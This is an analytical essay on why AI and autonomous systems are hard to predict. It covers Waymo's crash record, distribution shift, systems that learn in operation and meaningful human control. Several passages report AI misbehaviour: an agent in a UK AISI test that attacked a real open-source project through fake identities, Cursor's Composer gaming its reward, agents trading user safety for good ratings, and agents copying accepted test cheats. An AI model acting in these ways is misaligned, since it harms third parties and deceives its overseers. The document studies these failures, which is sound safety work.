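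These numbers don't settle Kalra and Paddock's question, which was about deaths. Their requirement was 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and states that it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The evidence on injuries is strong. At the human rate, Waymo would have had over 1,000 crashes with an injury over the distance it drove, and it had about 180.

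An outside check gives a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reviewed the crash reports that self-driving companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 68% fewer such crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't disclose how far their cars drive.

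The comparison also has more ordinary limits. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Its cities get hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped. The cars can also get help from remote staff, so the rates describe the software and the staff together.

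The biggest limit on using these data to predict a fixed system, though, is that Waymo pools its software releases. A long series of systems, each fixed for a time, drove the 271 million miles. Waymo defends pooling as normal in vehicle-safety research, and it evaluates each new release separately before deployment. But the current release's failure rate has to be estimated from far fewer miles. Suppose that release has driven 20 million miles with no serious injury. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 0.15 serious crashes per million miles, which is still below the human rate of 0.21, but we could conclude almost nothing about deaths from 20 million miles.

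### When the conditions change and the system does not

Suppose the fixed tractor never fails in clear weather but fails on one foggy trip in ten. During the summer tests, one trip in 1,000 is foggy, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In November, one trip in five is foggy, and the rate rises 200-fold to 1 in 50, although the tractor's parameters haven't changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was tested in and those it is used in. The summer tests could also have missed the problem. About 30 of the 30,000 trips would have been foggy, and the tractor had a 4% chance of completing all of them without failing.

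Rare situations make a system harder to predict even when overall conditions stay the same, because a test may contain too few of them to measure how the system handles them. Freeway construction is an example. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles there. Waymo opened freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025 and stopped them in May 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says that by June the company had filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. Waymo resumed freeway rides later that year.

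On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. A department spokesperson called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating normally on California's surface streets.

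The ban and the crash statistics are compatible. A car can have a very low injury rate on city streets and still handle closed freeway lanes badly, because the street miles include none. Three cars entered the same closure. Three human drivers would have made separate mistakes or followed one another, but cars that run the same software probably share the weakness. Their failures therefore tend to come in clusters, and a count of trips overstates the number of independent trials.

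After the recall report, anyone could foresee that a Waymo might enter another freeway work zone, but not which car or on what day. Nobody outside the company could estimate how often this would happen, because Waymo doesn't publish a comparable freeway figure. The absence of injuries doesn't show that the possible harm was limited. Waymo was working on fixes between May and November, so the software had presumably changed. The recurrence therefore also shows how hard it is to confirm a repair when the situation that tests it is rare.

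Interaction with other machines can also make a fixed system hard to predict. For example, two online shops might sell the same book, each using a fixed pricing program. One sets its price 1% below the rival's, to be the cheapest. The other charges 25% more than the rival, because its owner relies on a better reputation. Each program is simple, and its price is entirely predictable once the rival's price is known. But every round of repricing multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so after 20 rounds a book that started at €20 costs about €1,400. Testing either program against shops with stable prices would not have revealed the problem.

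Then there is the length of the task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To finish 90% of such tasks without a mistake, a system would need about 99.9% reliability per step. This assumes that errors are independent, which is crude. Agents often notice and repair errors, which improves the odds, but an early error that goes unnoticed can ruin every later step. Still, single-step tests are a poor guide to performance on long tasks, which are slow to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives an example from Anthropic's documents. Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour review before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared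 only afterwards, in monitored internal use, and the company acknowledged that long runs with network access were hard to test in a short period.

### A test agent on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, had a similar surprise. From 25 to 28 July 2026 it was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to the institute's incident report, quoted in Willison (2026), it made 122 attempts on two of its challenges and found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

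The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site The Record reports that the worst case involved Mythos 5, which attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other people's programs depend on. An agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how the agent also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. The institute knows of no resulting harm, and it later scanned around 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

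The conditions were unusual. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was running without its cyber safeguards for the evaluation, and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The institute accepted that its own choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree. But the testers were specialists in AI risk who had designed the test themselves, and they still had not foreseen the action or bounded its harm. They wrote that the activity reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

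If each of the 19 instances came from a separate attempt, roughly one attempt in six went wrong in this way. A tester who made only ten attempts would have had about an 18% chance of seeing no such failure. The supply-chain attack was rarer, so a small test could easily have missed it.

It was unclear whether the agent had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute as writing that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis so far presented "a mixed picture".

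A fixed model still has the parameters it had in July, so testers can investigate such a question by replaying the scenario. After an accident, investigators can't restore a human operator's earlier state of mind, and a system that learns in operation may have changed by the time they arrive. If testers give a fixed model the same instructions and the same records of earlier steps, each possible next action has the same probability as before. They can then add one sentence, such as a statement that the target is real, run the scenario many times with and without it, and attribute a difference in the attack rate to that sentence. They need many runs because the model picks its words at random, so one replay without an attack would prove little. The replay still can't be exact, because no one can restore the live internet, including the maintainer who answered, as it was.

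If the added sentence made no difference, the model might have given it little weight because an invented scenario could well include the same statement. Only tests of the July model can provide evidence about the July agent. Running a newer version through the same scenario would measure how the two versions differ, but it wouldn't explain why the first one attacked.

### Predictability as a design goal

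Developers usually try to make a system succeed as often as possible and then measure how often it does. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. A system is predictable in this sense if someone can tell in advance where it will give a good result and where it won't. Predicting exactly what it will do matters less, since people often use AI to get something they couldn't have produced themselves.

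The paper's main example is six self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One car's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is and another's on fog, while the last two show no pattern that a simple formula could capture. To simplify, suppose that one car fails on exactly the most winding 37.5% of journeys and another fails on a random 37.5%. The first car's owner can refuse those winding journeys and complete all the others, while the second car's owner faces a 37.5% chance of failure on every journey.

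*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns this into a measurement. A predictor receives the details of a case and gives a probability of success, and its error for that case is

(predicted probability − actual result)²

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A system's unpredictability is the smallest average error that any predictor within a given budget of data and computing power can reach. The budget matters because some patterns become visible only to a more powerful predictor. Chance sets a floor that no budget can remove. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even the best forecast has an average error of 0.21.

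The paper defines a "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which the system does well enough and a predictor can forecast its results accurately enough. The system should not operate outside this envelope. In one experiment the paper describes, a small model predicted when versions of the language model GPT-3 would fail at tidying up data. Refusing the cases with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

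The argument is convincing for systems that are otherwise equal, but it goes too far in putting predictability first. The paper acknowledges that "a model that always fails is fully predictable", and so looks for a balance between the two aims. That balance depends on how much is lost when a system refuses a task. A car that fails at random on 1% of journeys is less predictable than the car that fails only on winding roads, but it completes 99 journeys in 100, while the other completes only 62 or 63. For parcel deliveries, most people would choose the car that fails at random. If every failure killed someone, they would choose the other and not use it on winding roads.

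A more serious weakness is that rare disasters barely affect an average error. If a system causes a catastrophe once in a million uses, a predictor that always forecasts success has an average error of one in a million, so the system counts as almost perfectly predictable. Developers can partly correct this by predicting the amount of harm instead of success or failure, which the paper's definition allows. But they still need data about events that have seldom or never happened, and Kalra and Paddock found the same difficulty with road deaths. Limiting what the system can reach bounds the harm without any forecast, as with the coding agent that has only a copy to work on and no network access.

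The predictor can also fail when conditions change, since it too learns from past cases. One trained only on city streets might make wrong predictions with high confidence about a freeway work zone. With no human in the loop to act on its warning, the software has to refuse the task itself, and it needs a safe way to stop if fog sets in mid-journey.

California's order against Waymo works much like a validity envelope. The failures clustered in an easily recognised condition, so the state could take the cars off freeways and leave them on the streets where their record is good. Potter reports that before lifting the restriction, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. If Waymo had made predictability a design goal in the paper's sense, it would have had to set that limit itself before any car entered a closed lane.

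## How learning in operation changes what can be predicted

A clean test record supports a prediction about a fixed system because the policy in use is the one that produced the record. A system that learns in operation may have a different policy after its next trip. The argument that its test evidence expires goes like this:

1. Test results describe the policy that the testers ran.
2. When a system learns in operation, the policy in use is no longer that one.
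3. The results therefore support a claim about the policy in use only if something limits how far the two policies differ.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) deals with robot controllers that are updated between runs. A safety threshold based on data collected under one policy is valid only for that policy, because the next policy sends the robot along different paths. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a certificate that limits the chance of approving an unsafe learned policy for industrial processes. The certificate assumes that all the policies come from the same source, and the paper lists training that changes over time as a violation of that assumption.

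### How much a small change can matter

Suppose the freight-yard tractor makes 1,000 decisions per trip about whether to brake, and compare the tested version with an updated one on the same trip. As long as the two have agreed so far, the tractor is in the same place under both. Let *e* be the highest chance that they differ on the next decision. The chance that they agree on all *H* decisions of the trip is then at least (1 − *e*)ᴴ. Trips on which they agree throughout end the same way, so only the other trips can add failures:

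increase in failure rate ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ H × e

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a reinforcement learning paper, also pairs two policies so that they usually choose the same action. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) proves a version of the formula for language-model agents, comparing an agent that keeps its full working notes with one that keeps a compressed version.

If *e* is 0.0001 and *H* is 1,000, the limit is 0.1, or 1 trip in 10. That is 1,000 times the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 that the tractor's tests supported.

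An *e* of 0.0001 is realistic. If the tractor stops needlessly once every ten trips, or once in 10,000 decisions, an update that removed every needless stop and changed nothing else would have exactly this *e*. That update might do no harm, because every changed decision concerned a plastic bag. If the same number of changes all concerned crouching workers, one trip in ten could end in an accident. The formula gives the same limit in both cases because it depends only on how many decisions changed. The limit is therefore correct but usually far too pessimistic, and improving on it requires knowing which decisions changed.

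To keep the increase below 1 in 10,000, *e* would have to be below 1 in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need to replay 30 million recorded decisions on both versions without finding a difference. The 30,000 test trips contain that many, and a computer can replay them quickly. But almost any useful update would fail this check, because updates are meant to change how the system acts.

### Where the tractor's threshold settles

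The learning tractor described earlier raises its braking threshold by 0.001 after each needless stop and lowers it by 0.02 after each near miss. Suppose a more cautious manufacturer makes the second step 0.05. With one needless stop per 10 trips and one near miss per 10,000, the change over 10,000 trips at these rates would be

1,000 × 0.001 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.95

At that pace, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.40 in about 1,050 trips. One tractor making 20 trips a day reaches 0.40 in under two months, and 50 such tractors that pool their learning reach it in about a day.

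The rise slows down because a higher threshold means fewer needless stops and more near misses. On average it ends when the two steps cancel out:

0.001 × needless stops = 0.05 × near misses

The threshold therefore settles where needless stops are 50 times as common as near misses. If each 0.10 rise in the threshold halved needless stops and doubled near misses, it would settle at about 0.52, with about 224 needless stops and 4.5 near misses per 10,000 trips. Near misses would then be more than four times as common as in the tests, or seven times as common with the original step of 0.02.

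The engineers chose two step sizes, perhaps because both looked small, and that balance followed without anyone choosing it. Even if a near miss is about 50 times as bad as a needless stop, as they could argue, the rule fixes only the ratio of needless stops to near misses, so the number of near misses still depends on the yard. In a yard full of blowing plastic, the tractor would settle at a higher rate of both near misses and needless stops.

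### Feedback loops and badly specified rewards

The calculation above assumes that people in the yard carry on as before. If they instead notice the tractor braking later and start keeping out of its way, near misses fall and the threshold rises further. The yard's safety record, the usual evidence of safety, then improves while the tractor becomes more dangerous to anyone who hasn't learned to keep clear, such as a new temporary worker. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's actions affect the experience it later learns from, and EU law sets specific duties on such loops.

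The learning signal can also be wrong. If mud covers the short-range sensor and it detects only half of the near misses, the threshold settles where needless stops are only 25 times as common as actual near misses.

Cursor, the code-editor company that retrains its Composer model on live use, has found two such faults in its rewards. It originally discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The reward also depended partly on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking the user a clarifying question. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

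Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users object when the work doesn't get done. That is plausible when the user is a programmer who sees the result within the hour. It is much less plausible when the harm comes late or falls on someone who gives no feedback, such as a rejected loan applicant.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied what happens when agents learn from customer ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a memory of past actions and the feedback they had received, then a new request. In one case, a medical agent with a history of good ratings for reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the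 action that had earned good feedback over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memory, no model did so in any case. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the experiment measures how such memories affect agents, not how often agents form them.

In a second experiment, the memories formed on their own as an agent handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its results were stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded a customer with an unreasonable demand and received a high rating for it, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. Ten test requests give only a rough measurement, but the cause of the collapse is easy to follow.

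By contrast, safety declined gradually when Shao and colleagues had models retrain their own parameters over 200 steps. A tester could notice such a decline and extrapolate from it. The refund habit came from one conversation, so a test the day before would have given no warning.

### Hostile input

People can also mislead a learning system on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. For example, a worker who throws an empty plastic bag in front of the learning tractor 100 times raises its threshold by 0.10.

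The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it the company's latest experiment in "real-time machine learning". According to its website, Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Twitter users quickly got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic messages. Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours and said it would bring the chatbot back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

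People can trick fixed systems too, but the effect usually ends with the conversation. If a system learns from everyone it talks to, one person's input can change how it treats the next person.

Some modern agents extend their abilities by finding software online and saving it as a tool for later tasks, so they can take in malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, which gave them 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Refusal rates across six models ranged from 0.27% to 7.28%. An explicit instruction to check whether the project was safe raised refusals to almost 70% for the two models whose results the paper gives. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a malicious tool that passes the check once remains available for every later task.

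### Losing safe behaviour through ordinary work

A system can become less safe without anyone attacking it. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary programming problems, and the agent stored strategies it drew from them in its memory. Its refusal rate for requests for harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%.

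One could suspect that the extra text in the prompt was to blame, since long prompts can make language models less reliable. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this explanation. Their agents completed harmless tasks on websites and stored lessons from them, with no change to the model's parameters. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful web tasks. As a control, they removed the lessons and padded the instructions to the same length:

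| Model | Harmful tasks carried out, before learning | With stored lessons | With padding instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The padding had little effect, so the content of the lessons must explain most of the rise. The lessons describe how to get things done but never when to refuse. When the researchers filled the memory in advance, all seven models they tried got worse on all three safety benchmarks. When the memory kept growing during use, the rate of harmful actions rose early and no model returned to its starting level.

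However, part of the rise in unsafe responses came from agents getting better at their tasks. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a lesson turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On a benchmark of household tasks, between 18% and 39% of those cases, depending on the model, happened because the lesson corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had previously been safe only because it had failed at the task. On the web tasks the share was at most 17%, so corrected formatting can't explain most of the rise there.

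Zhao and colleagues found that letting agents learn from refusals as well reduced the harm but made them refuse harmless requests too. Agents can also lose ordinary skills as they learn. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents got worse at tasks they had already mastered, whether they changed their parameters, memory, skills or workflow. When they changed their memory, new entries displaced useful old ones or competed with them.

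### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share a memory, one agent's actions can change the others. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) described rule-breaking strategies spreading through groups of agents that learned from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured the effect in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat,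 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. One explanation is that the record contained code that passed a test no agent could pass without cheating. Agents also copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted.

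All of these agents had fixed parameters. A developer who tested one agent alone would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, but the same model would have cheated nearly every time in a team where one cheat had been accepted. The test result would have stopped applying without any retraining, because the agents tested alone had no shared record to read.

The habit mostly didn't last, though. Agents that moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater raised the cheating rate to 30% within a few rounds, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the effect therefore came from what the agents could see at the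 time. Clearing the record between tasks might remove much of it, but would also erase the honest work in the record.

The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of them.

### The case for learning

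Learning in operation makes some things harder to predict, but a fixed system's failure rate can also change with conditions. The fixed tractor failed 200 times as often in a foggy November as in summer, so people who want a steady failure rate may need a system that adapts.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) forecast how much share prices would swing each day and put a range around each forecast, aiming for 10% of outcomes to fall outside it. One version kept the target setting fixed, while the other adjusted it daily. During the 2008 financial crisis, outcomes for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell outside the fixed version's ranges far more often than intended, while the adaptive version's rate stayed close to 10%. The paper shows only four of the twelve shares tested, which Gibbs and Candès selected because the fixed method clearly failed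 on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Their adaptive method has the same form as the tractor's rule. The setting αₜ determines the width of the range, with a higher value giving a narrower one. After each day, the method changes it as follows:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The setting can hold steady only if hits are nine times as common as misses, which means an error rate of 10%. The tractor's manufacturer got a ratio of 50 by accident, whereas Gibbs and Candès chose the step sizes to produce the error rate they wanted.

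They prove that after *T* predictions

|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T)

If the setting starts at 0.1, the error rate after 10,000 predictions must lie between about 8.2% and 11.8%. The proof needs no assumption about the data, so the result would hold even if an opponent chose the outcomes. The result holds because the setting can't keep drifting in one direction. Once it falls below 0, the range covers every possible outcome, so the next prediction can't miss and the setting rises again.

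The guarantee relies on two things outside the data: the system must find out after every prediction whether it was wrong, and it must have a fallback that is never wrong. A forecaster can give an infinitely wide range, and a tractor can stay still, but a car in the middle lane of a freeway has no such fallback. Feedback is also often incomplete. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) develops a method for cases where the system learns only part of the result.

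The same rule could hold the tractor to one near miss per 10,000 trips:

next threshold = threshold + 0.05 × (0.0001 − m)

where *m* is 1 after a near miss and 0 otherwise. A trip without a near miss raises the threshold by 0.000005, and a near miss lowers it by almost 0.05. Starting from 0.30, the total can never exceed one near miss per 10,000 trips by more than seven, however the yard changes, because the tractor stops moving when the threshold reaches 0.

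That guarantee holds for the total, but not for any particular day. Suppose a pool of 50 tractors has 100 quiet days, or 100,000 trips, without a near miss. The threshold rises to 0.80. If the yard then gets busy, the tractors could have 17 near misses in a single day before they stopped moving. This is within the guarantee, which allows 10 for the 100,000 trips plus the extra seven. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) describes the method as replacing a guarantee for each case with an average over all of them.

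A forecaster can also achieve the right average error rate without predicting anything. One that says on nine days out of ten that anything might happen, and on the tenth rules out every outcome, has an error rate of exactly 10%. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) makes this objection to long-run guarantees in general.

A strict guarantee can even make a system less accurate when the data are stable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with a 10% error rate will make about 1,000 errors in 10,000 predictions, give or take 30 through luck alone. If the guarantee allows a deviation of only five errors, the forecaster has to correct for luck, and becomes too cautious after a bad run and too careless after a good one. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyses guarantees that keep the average error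 over *T* predictions within a constant times *T* to the power −β of the target. Up to β = ½, a system can meet the guarantee without losing accuracy on stable data, apart from constant factors. Above ½, the loss of accuracy grows with β. The constant-step method that Gibbs and Candès used has β = 1, the top of the range.

### Regret bounds

Another common guarantee compares a learning system with the best fixed setting that someone could have chosen with hindsight:

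regret = total loss of the system − total loss of the best fixed setting

The standard guarantee is that regret over T decisions stays below a constant times √T. As T grows, the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero, and the system does about as well as the best fixed setting. The usual proofs assume that losses have an upper limit and that the system learns its loss after each decision. They also require either a short list of possible settings or a loss curve with a single valley, which large neural networks don't have.

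For rare harms this guarantee is very weak. Let the loss be 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise, and let the constant be 1. Over 10,000 trips the guarantee allows up to 100 more near misses than the best fixed setting would have had, although the tests predicted only one near miss in that many trips. The permitted excess falls to 1 per 10,000 trips only after 100 million trips, which would take a fleet of 50 tractors more than 270 years.

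Comparing a system with the best single threshold in hindsight can also mislead. If the best threshold is 0.40 in summer and 0.20 in winter, the best single threshold for the whole year may be bad in both seasons, so a system can match it and still perform badly. Liang and colleagues therefore consider this comparison poorly suited to drifting conditions. They instead add up how far the chance of an error is from the target at each moment, and their algorithm detects drift and updates the data it uses. But they assume that the data points are independent, which suits weather better than a freight yard, where people react to what the tractor did the day before.

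### Constrained updates

Constrained updates address the gap in the argument about expired evidence by limiting how far a new policy may move from a tested one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy whose risk is already acceptable and a new policy optimised for performance. It caps the new policy's probability of each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the safe policy gives a certain answer once in 1,000 times and β is 5, the new one can give it roughly five times in 1,000.

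The method chooses β from the safe policy's own record. It gives more weight to past cases that the new policy would produce more often, estimates the risk, and raises β step by step until the estimate reaches the user's limit. Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where α is the risk the user accepts, *B* is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap would change if one past case were different. For a limit of 5%, a maximum loss of 1 and an ε of 0.01, the expected loss is at most about 6%.

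The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe, that the system can calculate the probabilities of its own actions, and that the situations it meets stay the same. It also uses exact weights, which take too much computation in practice, so the researchers approximate them. In a synthetic test modelled on the design of biological molecules, the cap let the user hold the risk at a chosen level, whereas the share of unusable designs rose above 80% without it. The cap also improved the results, but only at limits above 60%, a failure rate that a laboratory might accept for designs but no one would accept for accidents.

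Long tasks are harder to constrain. If learning can make each action at most 1.01 times as likely as before, a sequence of 1,000 actions can still become up to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. Keeping that factor below 2 would require a cap of about 1.0007 on each decision, which would leave little room to learn.

Another approach is to widen the safety margin each time the policy changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers robots that move among others who react to them. If the old policy required a margin of 0.5 metres, the new policy must keep that margin plus an amount proportional to the size of the policy change. The old guarantee then still holds if the engineers know how strongly the others' paths respond to a change in the robot's policy, which is hard to establish when the others are people.

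The manufacturer of the learning tractor has a simpler option, because only one number changes. It can cap the threshold at 0.40 and run the safety tests at that setting. At any lower setting, the tractor brakes for everything it would brake for at 0.40, and for some other things. As long as the extra stops don't cause accidents and conditions in the yard stay the same, the test results cover every version that learning can produce.

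## Human control without intervention

A manufacturer that caps the learning tractor's threshold at 0.40, and tests it at that setting, limits the threshold on every later trip, even though nobody watches the trips. People disagree about whether this is control. Some hold that control requires a person who can step in, so nobody controls a system that is off the loop. Others hold that people can control a system through what they build into it, much as someone who sets an alarm clock controls when it rings, even while asleep.

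### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops the second view. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many people endorsed it without a detailed theory of its meaning. Some scholars held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can have morally relevant control from a distance, in time as well as space. They also think that being present isn't enough, since a person can be present but lack the information or options to influence what happens.

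Their starting point is a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who can't go out to help someone in the street fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process, which gives two conditions:

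- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, it would act differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects.

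A system can produce good results without meeting the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its test photos but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. They illustrate the tracing condition with a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

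Both conditions are necessary for control, but meeting them doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can still have meaningful control over it. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control, rather than having a human in the loop, as its standard for targeting, and to establish that control at several stages of development and use.

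### The two tractors

For the fixed tractor, the most important reason is that it must not hit anyone. In clear weather it brakes for people and drives on when the path is empty, so it tracks that reason. In fog it fails on one trip in ten, so it does not track that reason there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no figure for how reliable tracking must be and leave that to be judged for each purpose. A rule against driving in fog would restore tracking without changing the tractor's software. They make a similar point about self-driving cars, which could have separate lanes so that they never meet cyclists.

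Tracing could still fail if an engineer knows about the fog results but assumes that the yard manager decides when it is safe to drive, while the manager accepts that responsibility but has never heard of the results. Tracing requires the same person to know the results and accept the responsibility. Telling the manager is an easy remedy, and the results stay true of a fixed tractor until the next release.

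Learning could improve tracking, for example by making the tractor more careful in fog. But the uncapped tractor responds to the ratio of needless stops to near misses, which is only a proxy for safety, much as snow was a proxy for wolves. If experienced workers keep clear, the tractor can start braking later, even though the reason to protect a newcomer is as strong as before.

Tracing doesn't require anyone to know today's threshold. An engineer who understands the update rule and has tested the tractor at its cap knows what it can do. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a system that freely changes billions of parameters. The phrase "in a position to understand" is too loose here, because it could mean either an engineer who has test results for the current version or anyone who could have ordered tests, and only the engineer with the results has much control.

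### Limits on place, time and number

The simplest way to control an unattended system is to restrict what it can do. The tractor's software can refuse to leave the yard, to run after dark or to start when visibility is poor. An agent that pays invoices might have a cap of €200 per payment and 20 payments between reviews. Its greatest possible loss between reviews is then

20 × €200 = €4,000

This holds whatever the agent does, and whether or not it learns, as long as the bank's computer enforces the caps and the agent can't change them.

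The calculation can leave out some of the harm. Ten such agents can lose €40,000 together while each stays within its own cap. Some actions also have no maximum harm to multiply, such as sending an email with a confidential file attached, which could do more harm than all the payments.

### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, lets a complex controller run a machine while a simple one protects it:

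1. Engineers build a simple controller that they can verify, such as one that only brakes.
2. They work out the conditions from which this controller can still keep the machine safe.
3. The complex controller runs the machine. Several times a second, a small program checks whether those conditions will still hold at the next check, whatever the complex controller does in between.
4. If they might not, the simple controller takes over until there is enough margin again.

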